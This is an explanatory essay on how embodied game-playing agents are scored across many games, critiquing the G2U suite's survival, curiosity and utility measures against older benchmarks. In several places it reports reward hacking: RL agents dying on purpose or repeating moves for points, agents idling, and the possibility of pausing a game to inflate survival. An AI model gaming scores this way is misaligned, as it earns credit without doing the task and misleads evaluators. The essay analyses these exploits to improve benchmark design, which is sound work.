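# Evaluating embodied agents across many games: what survival, curiosity and utility scores can and cannot show

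## Games as tests of agents, and what a score is asked to show

An embodied agent is a system that perceives a world and acts in it through a body. In a video game, the body is the character on the screen, or sometimes only a cursor. Researchers have tested artificial players on games since the chess and checkers programs of the 1950s, largely for practical reasons: a game reacts to what the player does, is inexpensive to run many times, and usually has a built-in score. In much of the best-known work, researchers trained one agent for one game, but newer suites test a single agent on hundreds of unrelated games. The clearest example is Game-to-Unseen (G2U), a collection of about 1,000 games that Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues introduced in *IPR-1* (2025) along with their own agent, the Interactive Physical Reasoner (IPR).

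Unrelated games have no common unit, so a pinball score can't be added to a lap time. G2U therefore scores every game in the same three ways: how long the agent stays alive (survival), how widely it explores (curiosity) and how well it reaches the game's goals (utility). Zhang and colleagues also treat these scores as evidence about two abilities. Physical intuition is quickly anticipating how objects move, fall and collide, without explicit reasoning. Goal-directed reasoning is choosing actions for their expected contribution to a later goal. Most of the difficulty lies in inferring these abilities from the scores, a problem with a longer record in older test beds such as Atari games, the shooter VizDoom and Minecraft.

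### The vocabulary, in one platform game

CoinRun is simple enough to use in defining every term. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a simpler relative of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character.

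The **environment** is the level and its rules. At each time step the agent receives an **observation**, which in CoinRun is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, according to *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The agent then takes an **action**. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) lists the seven available actions: left, right, jump, down, jump-left, jump-right and do nothing. An **episode** is one run, which ends when the character dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. The **reward** is a number that the environment returns after each action. In CoinRun it is zero except when the character touches the coin. A **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

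Zhang and colleagues use the same formal loop to describe every game in their suite. At time t the game is in some state sₜ, which includes things off the screen, and the agent sees only an image xₜ. After action aₜ, the next state follows from a transition function T, so that sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ; φ), where φ stands for physical quantities such as gravity, friction and mass. A second function gives the reward, rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ). They locate the game's physics in T and its causality in R. This division suggests that an agent with physical intuition would have to know something about T, whatever the game rewards. None of the three scores measures that knowledge directly, because each is based on what happened while the agent played.

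Rewards often come late, so agents that learn from reward usually work with a discounted sum, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999 because a good CoinRun player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. At that setting, a coin 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value. With γ at 0.99, it would keep less than 1%, leaving almost no learning signal. How far ahead an agent appears to plan can therefore depend on the choice of γ.

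### Four kinds of player

G2U compares four families of agent, which differ in where their skill comes from.

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by acting, collecting reward, and shifting their policy towards actions that earned more. Zhang and colleagues use two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO adjusts the policy directly, while DQN estimates the value of each action and favours the highest. Such agents are good at exploiting a badly designed reward, and the supplement to *IPR-1* (2025) describes some that died on purpose or repeated a movement to collect points.

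Imitation agents learn from recordings of people playing. Each training example pairs what was on the screen with the buttons the player pressed, and the policy learns to reproduce those presses. Recordings with button data are scarce, so some projects infer the presses from video. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project, Video PreTraining, which used a small labelled set of Minecraft play to label a much larger body of online video.

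A world model learns to predict what will follow from an action. An agent built on one can try out moves in the model before making any of them in the game. The G2U comparison includes Genie, which predicts the pixels of future frames, V-JEPA 2, which predicts a compressed description of them, and DreamerV3, which learns its policy from imagined sequences.

Prompted vision-language models are trained on images and text but not on the games. A harness, the software around the model, sends it a screenshot with written instructions and converts its reply into button presses. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and an open model, Qwen3-VL, this way. Luo and colleagues report on newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games that come with no verbal instructions.

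IPR combines a vision-language model, which proposes several actions, with a world model, which predicts where each would lead. The agent carries out the action with the best predicted result. The same predictions also serve as the reward for training the vision-language model.

A sample prompt in the supplement, for a Game Boy platform game based on the *Bill & Ted* films, shows how much the harness can affect a score. The model gets the current frame, a list of goals and a table of nine buttons, and must reply with nine ones and zeros. The table says button A is jump, but the worked examples use B for jumping and A for a "special ability". If the tests used the prompt as printed, a model that followed the wrong instruction would press the wrong button at every gap, and the contradictory prompt, rather than a poor grasp of gravity, would explain its low survival score.

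### Survival, curiosity and utility in plain words

At the survival level, the agent must stay alive as long as possible and ignore the game's own objective. For curiosity, it must reach situations unlike those it has already seen, "like a baby", as Zhang and colleagues put it. Utility is success on the game's own terms, such as points, completed levels or a faster finish.

In CoinRun, survival, curiosity and utility scores can rate the same behaviour very differently. A character that stands still somewhere no monster reaches will be alive at step 1,000, but it will have explored nothing and have no coin. A character that runs straight to the coin and takes it at step 100 has played perfectly, yet if survival is the length of the episode, its survival score is a tenth of that of the character that stood still. A character that climbs every platform and then falls into a pit may score higher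 than both on curiosity.

Zhang and colleagues take the order of the levels from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a psychological theory that ranks human motives from food and safety at the base to self-fulfilment at the top. They draw survival, curiosity and utility as a pyramid and interpret this as a progression from physical intuition to goal-directed reasoning.

These ideas are separate, and the first lends little support to the second. Maslow ranked motives by how urgently people feel them, which doesn't settle which mental ability serves which motive. The idle character in CoinRun survives without anticipating anything, while the one that takes the coin has to time its jumps, so in this game physical anticipation contributes mostly to the score at the top of the pyramid. But many games punish idleness, and in a shooter full of projectiles a player survives mainly by predicting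 where they will go. Averaged over hundreds of games, survival might therefore track physical anticipation. However, that would be a finding about the particular games in the suite, and someone would have to establish it.

Zhang and colleagues use the levels to diagnose weaknesses in models. They conclude from the curiosity results that vision-language models lack forward prediction, and from the utility results that world models fail at goal-driven tasks. Both diagnoses are plausible, but they depend on the scores measuring the abilities the pyramid assigns to them.

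### Construct validity and its two tests

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with traits such as personality, which no instrument can measure directly. They call the property at stake construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. The paper used a team of 29 reviewers to examine 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target. The review did not cover game suites for embodied agents, but it gives no reason to expect them to be better.

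Two tests of construct validity matter most for a set of scores like G2U's. The convergent test checks that different measures of the same ability agree. If survival reflects physical intuition, agents that survive longest should also do well on questions such as where a thrown ball will land. The discriminant test checks that measures of different abilities give different results. If survival and utility ranked every agent in the same order, there would be little reason to think that they measured two abilities.

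The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two tests in 1959. In their design, researchers measure every trait by every method and put all the correlations in a grid. The grid reveals a third possibility, that two measures agree because they share a method. Two multiple-choice tests may rank people similarly only because some people are good at multiple choice.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, nearly all of which test question answering. For each pair of benchmarks they computed a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often correlated as strongly as two benchmarks of the same kind.

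They then tested, for each pair of benchmarks, how much better they could predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly if they gave it two ability scores, one per benchmark, instead of a single shared score. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the gain was 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. If anything, separate scores helped slightly less when the benchmarks were supposed to test different abilities than when they were supposed to test the same one.

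In a comparison across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A benchmark meant to detect social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. One of its questions describes two people who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A wrong answer could come from prejudice or from poor reasoning. Similarly, an agent that falls into a pit may have misjudged the jump or pressed the wrong button.

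These results need some care because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability. If strong models are strong at everything, even excellent tests of separate skills will produce similar rankings. G2U may have less of this problem, because its four families are built so differently that their strengths need not rise together. Its method puts it at a disadvantage, though, because the three scores come from the same games through the same controls, and an agent that dies early has little time to explore or finish anything.

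### Performance, ability and transfer

People use the same score to support three different claims. The performance claim is that the agent did well in these games. The ability claim is that it has physical intuition, or can reason towards goals. The transfer claim is that it will do well elsewhere, in new levels, new games or the physical world. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object to how readily people move from one claim to another, treating narrow results, such as those on exam questions, as proof of general reasoning. *Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's policy guide to their framework, notes that solving mathematical olympiad problems does not by itself establish expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also draws on common sense and adaptability.

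A performance claim should rest on enough episodes and fully describe the test conditions. Cobbe and colleagues averaged each result over 10,000 episodes and repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training levels. This is unusually thorough, since only 16.0% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The conditions matter because, as Luo and colleagues stress, a score reflects the whole configured system, including the harness, not just the model.

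A claim about transfer needs evidence from environments the agent was not trained on. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did substantially worse on the new ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. A sound claim about performance on the training levels would therefore have been a poor forecast of performance on new ones. Even this is a mild test of transfer, since the controls, the rules and the location of the coin stay the same.

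Claims about ability need the convergent and discriminant tests, as well as experiments that separate two explanations of the same success. In ordinary levels of the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on agents that learn the wrong goal, reports that when the coin was placed elsewhere, a trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

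Testing the agent on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed this, however many levels were used. The agent could have passed every such transfer test, and the obvious conclusion, that it had learned to seek coins, would still have been false. An agent can also fail a transfer test despite having the ability being tested. It may anticipate falls and collisions perfectly well and still die within seconds in a new game because the button that used to make it jump now opens a menu.

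## How suites of many games are put together

Anyone building a suite has to decide where the games come from, what controls the agent gets and what counts as doing well. Researchers working with Atari, VizDoom and Minecraft made these choices very differently, and G2U combines elements of all their approaches.

### One console: the Arcade Learning Environment

The Arcade Learning Environment runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced it because tuning a method to one problem reveals little about how much expert work it would take to adapt it to another. They wanted games that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might face in practice, and made by someone else. Because Atari's programmers had no agent in mind, their games guard against the subtle bias that can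 arise when researchers design both the agent and the test, and the test ends up suiting the agent.

Every game on the console uses the same joystick, whose nine positions and one button make 18 actions. The environment reads the score from the game, so researchers don't have to define success themselves. Bellemare and colleagues developed their methods on five games, then drew 50 test games at random from 123 eligible ones. Because the draw was random, a result on the 50 is also evidence about the rest of the 123.

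A game's built-in score can still reward strange play, such as stalling in *Tennis*. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) adds that Atari games are nearly deterministic, so an agent can come close to memorising a sequence of button presses. Fifty games give plenty of variety between games but very little within each one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) also showed that researchers using the same games tested their agents in different ways.

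*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) raises a problem that matters more for G2U. In many Atari games, a player who doesn't make the winning moves gets stuck or dies, so even agents that seek only novelty and never receive the game's reward tend to get high scores. In such games, staying alive, seeing new things and earning points call for much the same behaviour, and it would be hard to tell them apart using three scores.

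### One engine: VizDoom

Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) objected that Atari games are two-dimensional, show the character from outside and hardly resemble the world a robot works in. They built their platform, *ViZDoom*, on the 1993 shooter *Doom*, partly because its code was open and easy to modify. A researcher can draw a new map, program what happens in it, and choose what ends the episode and what earns reward. The game can also pause until the agent chooses an action.

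The platform comes with small ready-made scenarios. The table lists five, with their rewards as given in ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*. A tick is one step of the game's clock, which runs at 35 ticks a second in normal play.

| Scenario | What the player faces | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Health Gathering | An acid floor that drains health, with medkits lying around | +1 per tick alive, −100 for dying |
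| Take Cover | Monsters throwing fireballs; the player can only move left or right | +1 per tick alive |
| My Way Home | Connected rooms, one of which contains a green vest | +1 for the vest, −0.0001 per tick |
| Deadly Corridor | Six shooting monsters between the player and a vest | Progress towards the vest, −100 for dying |
| Predict Position | A walking monster and a launcher with a single rocket | +1 for a kill, −0.0001 per tick |

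VizDoom had separate tests of staying alive, finding a place and reaching a goal years before G2U. Its scenarios also show that tests of the same kind can require different abilities. Health Gathering and Take Cover both reward survival, but in Take Cover the player has to judge where fireballs are going, while in Health Gathering it mainly has to discover that medkits heal and walk to them. Surviving longer in Take Cover is therefore much better evidence that an agent can anticipate how objects will move.

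Predict Position is better still, because the rocket takes time to arrive and the player must aim at where the monster will be. In G2U's scheme that would count as utility, because killing the monster is the goal. My Way Home may not test exploration in a trained agent, because the vest is in the same room every time. The agent could learn the way there without getting any better at exploring.

### Minecraft: measuring play that has no score

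Minecraft has no score to maximise and no story to finish, so researchers must supply their own measure. The simplest choice is a chain of items. To obtain a diamond, a player must collect wood and stone, make tools, and use those tools to reach better materials. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 20 sub-goals along the way, which often take hours. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) sets a diamond shovel as the goal, which takes one more crafting step, and rewards the agent for each new item needed to make it.

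Item milestones give partial credit and need no judge, but they reward only one line of play. Differences in task setup can also easily make results incomparable. Milani and colleagues report that many supposed solutions of the diamond task relied on giving the agent the full state of the game instead of images, heavily restricting its actions, or simplifying the game's rules.

A longer list of tasks covers more of the game. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has 1,581 tasks generated from templates in four groups: survival, harvesting, tool-making and combat. The program checks success in these directly. There are also 1,560 creative tasks, such as building a haunted house. The team wrote 216 of these by hand, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and had the language model GPT-3 write the other 302. A model trained on Minecraft videos scores the creative tasks by how well a clip matches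 the written goal. Fan and colleagues found that it agreed well with human judges on a subset, but they also used it as the reward when training their agent. An agent trained this way may learn to score higher without getting better at the task.

Long task lists also contain weak tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that two of MineDojo's creative tasks both required a nether portal, and that others, such as building a life-sized replica of "your house", were impossible even for people. Their own suite, MCU, has 3,452 basic tasks. GPT-4o sets up each task's starting conditions, writes the criteria for judging it and rates video of the attempt. Its ratings have 91.5% agreement with human ratings.

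The mix of tasks in a suite matters as much as the number. *MineLand* (2024) offers 6,053 tasks, including 2,232 combat tasks and only 45 survival tasks. In an average over the 4,499 tasks in its survival, harvesting, tool-making and combat groups, combat would have about half the weight and survival 1%. An agent could die in every survival task and its average would barely change.

BASALT, the competition that Shah and colleagues designed, scores agents by human judgement instead of a formula. Its four tasks are to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build an animal pen and fill it, and build a house in the style of the surrounding village. Human raters watch videos of two agents attempting the same task and say which did better. TrueSkill, a rating system that infers skill from wins and losses, converts these choices into scores. The organisers then rescale the scores within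 each task to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and average them across the four tasks.

The rescaling was meant to stop any one task from dominating, but it failed to do so in 2021. The leaderboard in *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) lists the team KAIROS first with an average of 0.67, thanks to a score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its other scores were −0.23, 0.15 and −0.06. The runner-up, obsidian, averaged 0.61 and beat KAIROS on all three other tasks. Which team had the better general agent depends on whether one very good waterfall score should make up for three mediocre scores.

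Human judges can recognise a house that suits its village, a judgement that would be very hard to program, but they are slow. Milani and colleagues' 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours, more than five minutes each. At that rate, nobody could compare 30 agents across 1,000 games with any precision.

### Crafter's list of achievements

Hafner built Crafter, a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. *CrafterDojo* (2025) compares its role to that of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that image researchers use for quick checks before larger experiments. Every episode takes place in a new world, so memorising button presses doesn't help. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood and drinking water to making an iron pickaxe and finding a diamond.

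Hafner measures how often the agent unlocks each achievement and combines the success rates with a form of geometric mean:

S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives more weight to gains on achievements the agent rarely unlocks. Raising the diamond rate from 0 to 1% adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the sum, about 13 times the 0.053 added by raising the wood rate from 90 to 95%. If sᵢ were a fraction between 0 and 1 instead, the wood improvement would add more than the diamond improvement.

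The score therefore favours agents that try many things. In Hafner's tests, an agent trained only to seek novelty scored 2.0, while random play scored 1.6. The novelty-seeking agent still collected less reward on average (0.7, compared with 2.1 for random play), though reward varied a lot between runs. Human experts scored 50.5, and the best agent of the time scored 10.0. Hafner also warns that agents trained on the reward are not being trained for this score, and that this can change their ranking.

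In Crafter, a player who does nothing dies, because food, water and rest run down and zombies attack. Hafner points out that in many earlier environments, doing nothing was a good way to survive. Fixing this problem in one game is easier than checking for it in 1,000 games.

### What G2U contains

G2U takes most of its games ready-made, as the Arcade Learning Environment does, but from many more sources. *IPR-1* lists 863 retro console titles, 134 browser games and three commercial games (*Portal 2*, *Astroneer* and Minecraft). The retro titles run through Stable-Retro, an open-source library for emulating consoles such as the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) and the Sega Genesis. Many of the browser games use modern physics engines and need a mouse.

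Each source of games needs its own wrapper. For browser games, Zhang and colleagues read variables such as score and remaining lives where the page exposes them. They treat the commercial games as sealed applications. According to the supplement to *IPR-1*, they labelled about 150 frames from each commercial game by hand and trained a detector to find relevant objects, such as the cubes and portals of *Portal 2*. The detector's output is used in both the agent's prompts and the evaluation, so a missed portal could affect both the information the agent receives and its score.

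Seven labels describe each game:

| Axis | Examples of its values |
|---|---|
| Game category | Platformer, shooter, racing, fighting |
| Control interface | NES controller, Genesis controller, mouse and keyboard |
| Visual complexity | From primitive to complex |
| View | From above, from the side, through the character's eyes |
| Causal mechanism | Combat, collection, punishment, construction |
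| Physical principle | Gravity, contact, projectile motion, inertia, friction |
| Operational difficulty | From trivial to hard |

Some of these are easier to assign than others. A platform game involves gravity, contact and inertia, so choosing its dominant principle takes some judgement. Zhang and colleagues estimate operational difficulty from how often people press the controls and how varied the presses are. This measures how busy the player's hands are and depends little on how far ahead the player must think, so a fighting game played by hammering buttons is rated harder than a puzzle that needs one well-chosen move.

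For every title they also recorded four minutes of human play from at least two people, adding a third when the scores differed by more than a factor of about 1.5. At four minutes a title, the whole suite comes to roughly 67 hours, compared with the 361 hours Milani and colleagues collected for BASALT's four tasks. Four minutes is plenty for a fast arcade game, but a player may not get past the opening of a role-playing game in that time.

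Annotators tagged short stretches of this play with the action (jump, dodge, grab), the local physics (a fall under gravity, a slide under friction) and simple causal links, such as a switch that opens a door. Zhang and colleagues then removed menus and cut-scenes and thinned out long idle periods.

Some of the information in the games' annotations also reaches the players. When such notes are available, the prompts for vision-language models can include statements that a projectile follows a parabola or that a platform collapses when stepped on. These statements are useful to a player, but a test of physical intuition should leave the model to work them out for itself. A vision-language model that dodges the projectile may be relying on the prompt instead of its own physical intuition.

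The main comparison uses 200 games, which Zhang and colleagues say match the full suite in game type, controls, physics and causal structure. A table of raw scores in the supplement also lists 200 games, presumably the same ones. It labels 199 of them with an old console and leaves one label blank. A sample that matched the full suite by source would have included about 27 browser games. If the table lists the games in the main comparison, the results are about retro console games and exclude the mouse-driven games with modern physics.

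### Breadth against control

If an agent lasts longer in *Joust*, where the player rides a flying bird, than in the space shooter *Gradius*, researchers cannot tell whether the cause is gravity, controls, graphics, enemy behaviour or speed, because the games differ in all of them. The seven labels help a little because they let researchers compare groups of games instead of pairs, but some labels tend to occur together. Platform games usually have gravity and a side view, and shooters have many projectiles. An agent that does badly in the "gravity" group may therefore just be bad at platform games.

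The comparison is easy to arrange within a single engine. A researcher can slow the fireballs in Take Cover and leave everything else alone. If the agent then lives longer, the change in speed was responsible. But this result is about dodging fireballs on a flat floor in *Doom* with two buttons, and the researcher would need further experiments to show that it applies to falling blocks or bouncing balls.

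Procgen, which Luo and colleagues discuss, has 16 simple games with program-generated levels, including CoinRun. Each game's rules stay fixed while the layout changes, so success on new levels is only weak evidence of how well an agent would do in other games.

G2U is designed for breadth, which makes it useful for testing whether one agent can cope with many games but a poor way to find out why the agent fails in a particular game. Explaining such a failure in terms of physics requires a second, more controlled experiment.

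### Are 1,000 titles 1,000 tests?

Versions of the same game and entries in the same series should probably not count as separate games if the aim is to say something about games in general. *Space Harrier*, *Twin Cobra*, *Bubble Bobble*, *Renegade* and *Predator 2* each appear on two consoles in the supplement's table, and *Thunder Force* appears three times. The *Gradius* family has six entries: three numbered games, the spin-off *Life Force*, and two versions of the parody *Parodius*. An agent that can steer a small spaceship between bullets will have an advantage in all six.

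The genres are uneven too. Of the 200 games in the table, 101 are under "Action", 54 under shooters, 32 under platformers and 13 under fighting. "Action" includes *Tetris* as well as the scrolling shooters *R-Type*, *Zero Wing* and *1943*, so the table undercounts shooters. With categories this loose, balancing the sample by category doesn't ensure much variety.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the cost. If n games fall into groups of m similar games, they carry about as much information as

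n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent games. Here ρ is the correlation between two games in the same group, measured on whatever is being compared, such as one agent's lead over another. Take 1,000 games in 20 groups of 50. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 170 independent games, and if it is 0.3, about 64. These values of ρ are only illustrations, but they show that quite weak resemblance within genres can remove most of the apparent sample. Adding more scrolling shooters would do little to help.

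Still, 170 games would be a large sample for this field, and near-duplicates such as ports are useful. A port usually keeps the rules but changes the graphics and controller, so comparing an agent's scores on two ports is a rough test of whether it depends on appearance. But good scores on both shouldn't count as two separate confirmations that the agent understands physics.

### Newer suites that chose differently

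NitroGen is an agent trained on video from more than 1,000 games, but its evaluation set has only ten. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) defines three tasks in each of five 2D and five 3D commercial games. Of these 30 tasks, 11 involve combat, 10 involve navigation, and 9 use a mechanic specific to one game. Every task has a definite start and goal, and people judge whether the agent succeeded. All ten games use the same gamepad layout, with 16 buttons and two joysticks.

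This avoids some of G2U's problems. Success means reaching a stated goal, so nobody has to invent a measure that works for both *Tetris* and a boxing game. The games are modern, and two of them generate new levels for each run. However, each task gets only five attempts, or 15 per game, so one lucky success raises a game's average by almost seven percentage points. The tasks also test planning less than their length might suggest, because Magne and colleagues chose situations where the opening image gives enough context to act correctly and left out tasks that need written instructions.

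ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games instead of commercial ones, and the agent must work out the rules, the controls and the goal by playing. Guides to *Bubble Bobble* have been online for decades, so a model may have trained on them, but it can't have trained on a guide to a game that is new to it. The drawback is that a small group of designers decides what the games are like. Bellemare and colleagues wanted games made by people with no stake in the experiment, a description that fits the makers of *Bubble Bobble* better than it fits benchmark designers.

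## What the survival, curiosity and utility formulas compute

G2U's scores use the length of an episode, the images on the screen and some kind of result, because every game has these. A measure that refers to blocks or punches wouldn't work for both *Tetris* and a boxing game. Much of what an agent can do to raise each score is clear from the formula alone.

Zhang and colleagues define the scores in both the main text of *IPR-1* and its supplement. The definitions of survival and curiosity differ between the two in ways that can affect the results.

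### Survival: counting steps

The main text divides the agent's average episode length, E[T], by a typical lifetime for the game:

survival = E[T] / T_typ

The paper's example of a typical lifetime is the median lifetime under a random policy, in which the agent presses buttons at random. If that median is 200 steps, an agent that lasts 600 steps scores 3.

The supplement to *IPR-1* uses a different divisor:

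H = 10^(⌊log₁₀ L_rand⌋ + 1)

Here L_rand is the average lifetime of random play, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. H is therefore the first power of ten above L_rand. The stated aim is to keep scores in a comparable range without dividing by the exact random baseline.

This works badly near a power of ten. If random play lasts 99 steps on average, H is 100 and random play scores 0.99, but if it lasts 100 steps, H is 1,000 and it scores 0.10. An agent that lives three times as long as random play would score 2.97 in the first game and 0.30 in the second, so the first would count about ten times as much in an average across games. Researchers also have to estimate L_rand from a limited number of runs, so luck could decide whether H is 100 or 1,000 for such a game.

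In the main results, Zhang and colleagues rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. This removes the problem, because H appears in every term:

(L_agent/H − L_rand/H) / (L_human/H − L_rand/H) = (L_agent − L_rand) / (L_human − L_rand)

The divisor Zhang and colleagues chose does not affect the rescaled score. A score of 0.25 means the agent's lifetime was a quarter of the way from the random lifetime to the human one. If random play lasts 400 steps and a person lasts 2,000, the agent lasted 800.

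The divisor may still matter in a smaller experiment that compares variants of IPR, because the table of results doesn't state its scale. In that table, the underlying vision-language model scores 0.62 on survival before training and 1.00 after training with PPO, while IPR scores 0.76. In the main comparison, which uses different games, the untrained model averages only 0.105 on the rescaled measure. If the table's scores are not rescaled, games whose random lifetime falls just below a power of ten have the most influence on the finding that PPO survives best.

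The two accounts also end the count at different points. The main text counts the whole episode, however it ends, so in a fighting game a player who knocks out the opponent in ten seconds could score lower than one who blocks until time runs out. The supplement counts steps until an "irreversible failure", and its examples include both losing all lives and falling into a death pit. In many platform games a fall takes only one of the player's three lives, so the score depends heavily on which of these events ends the count.

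### Idling and pausing

The survival score counts a step spent standing still as much as a step spent dodging a rocket, so the idle character in CoinRun scores very well. A long life is good evidence that an agent anticipates danger, but only in games where doing nothing would have killed it.

Agents do idle in G2U. The supplement to *IPR-1* reports that the world-model agents often "collapse into inaction" when their value estimates become uncertain or feedback is lacking. DreamerV3 sometimes stood still, and V-JEPA 2 sometimes sent the controller a row of zeros, pressing no buttons. An imitation agent built on Qwen3-VL also fell into idling or repeating a single action.

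The raw game scores in the supplement are consistent with this. DreamerV3 and V-JEPA 2 scored zero in all 13 fighting games, while random button presses earned points in nine of them. An agent that never attacks would produce this pattern, as would one that keeps retreating. The supplement describes DreamerV3 persistently moving left to avoid enemies.

Passivity doesn't seem to have helped the world models survive long overall, since their average survival scores were only about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for IPR. Staying idle probably shortens survival in many of the games. But standing still could work very well in some games without the average showing it. A simple check would be to run every game with an agent that never presses a button. In any game where this agent outlives random play, a good survival score means little. Zhang and colleagues included a random agent and human players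 as controls, but no idle agent.

Pausing is an even easier way to stay alive. In 2013 a program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy VII paused *Tetris* just before it would have lost. The blocks in *Tetris* keep coming, so a player about to lose can avoid losing only by stopping the game.

G2U's agents may have the same option. The supplement's sample prompt tells the model that the START button pauses the game, and annotators labeled some actions "pause/resume". If the emulator keeps counting steps during a pause, an agent could reach the longest survival time the test allows by pressing START once. The developers could prevent this by disabling the button or by not counting paused steps. The supplement describes removing menus from the human recordings but gives no such rule for the agents' episodes.

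### Curiosity: measuring the spread of images

Zhang and colleagues compute the curiosity score by sampling frames from each episode and passing them through CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Images with similar content tend to have points that are close together. The score measures how spread out the episode's points are.

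The measure of spread is magnitude, which can be thought of as the number of effectively distinct points in a set. *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the "effective size" of a space at multiple scales. The paper uses magnitude to estimate the diversity of data and to detect mode collapse, in which a generative model keeps producing much the same output.

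For n points, let dᵢⱼ be the distance between points i and j, and let t be a positive number that sets the scale. The first step is to build a table of similarities, the matrix Z, with entries

Zᵢⱼ = exp(−t dᵢⱼ)

Each point has similarity 1 to itself and near 0 to distant points. Magnitude is the sum of the entries of Z⁻¹, the inverse of the similarity matrix.

Two points are enough to show how this works. Write q for their similarity, exp(−td). The matrix Z has 1s on the diagonal and q in the other two places. Its inverse has 1/(1 − q²) on the diagonal and −q/(1 − q²) elsewhere. The four entries add up to (2 − 2q)/(1 − q²), which simplifies to

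magnitude = 2 / (1 + exp(−td))

The result is about 1 when the points are very close together, so they count as one point, and about 2 when they are far apart. For example, td = 0.1 gives 1.05, td = 1 gives 1.46 and td = 5 gives 1.99.

Near-duplicate frames add very little to the magnitude, even when there are many of them. If n frames all have the same similarity q to one another, their magnitude is n/[1 + (n − 1)q]. Fifty frames with similarity 0.9 count as about 1.1 frames, and fifty with similarity 0.1 count as about 8.5. A formula of the same form gives the number of independent games equivalent to a group of similar games.

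The result depends on t, which sets how finely frames are distinguished. At a small t, all the frames count as one, while at a very large t, any two frames that differ at all count as separate. To avoid choosing a single value, the main text of *IPR-1* plots magnitude against t and uses the area under the curve as the curiosity score.

The researchers must still choose where the curve ends. Two frames whose embeddings are 0.1 apart count as 1.02 frames when magnitude is averaged over values of t from 0 to 1, and as 1.24 when it is averaged from 0 to 10. A wider range therefore gives more credit for small visual changes. It can also give more credit for long episodes, because at large t the magnitude approaches the number of different frames in the sample. If the researchers sample at a fixed rate, an agent that stays alive longer supplies more frames and can score higher on curiosity for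 that reason alone.

Neither account of G2U gives the range of t or the number of frames. The supplement describes the score more loosely, as the volume of the region the agent's path covers, and adds that the score stops rising when the agent returns to familiar places.

### Scenery and rules

A character that holds down the right arrow might walk past ten different backgrounds. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the ten embeddings lie on a straight line, with neighbours 1 apart. The magnitude of points on a line is 1 plus the sum of tanh(t × gap/2) over the gaps between neighbours. With t = 1, the nine gaps give a magnitude of 5.16.

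Another character might stay in one room and learn a rule of the game, that a lever opens a small hatch. If the images with the hatch open and closed are 0.1 apart, the magnitude at t = 1 is 1.05, however many times the character tests the lever. The character that walked right may have learned nothing, yet its magnitude is almost five times as high.

In many shooters the background scrolls by itself. An agent that presses nothing still sees new scenery until something hits it, so part of its curiosity score depends on how long it stays alive.

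Understanding a rule can raise the curiosity score indirectly. If the hatch leads to a cave, a character that opens it can then see the cave. In adventure games with locked doors and hidden areas, reaching new scenery may require considerable understanding, and the score should reflect that. In a game that scrolls automatically, the score probably won't reflect understanding. The score alone doesn't show whether understanding contributed.

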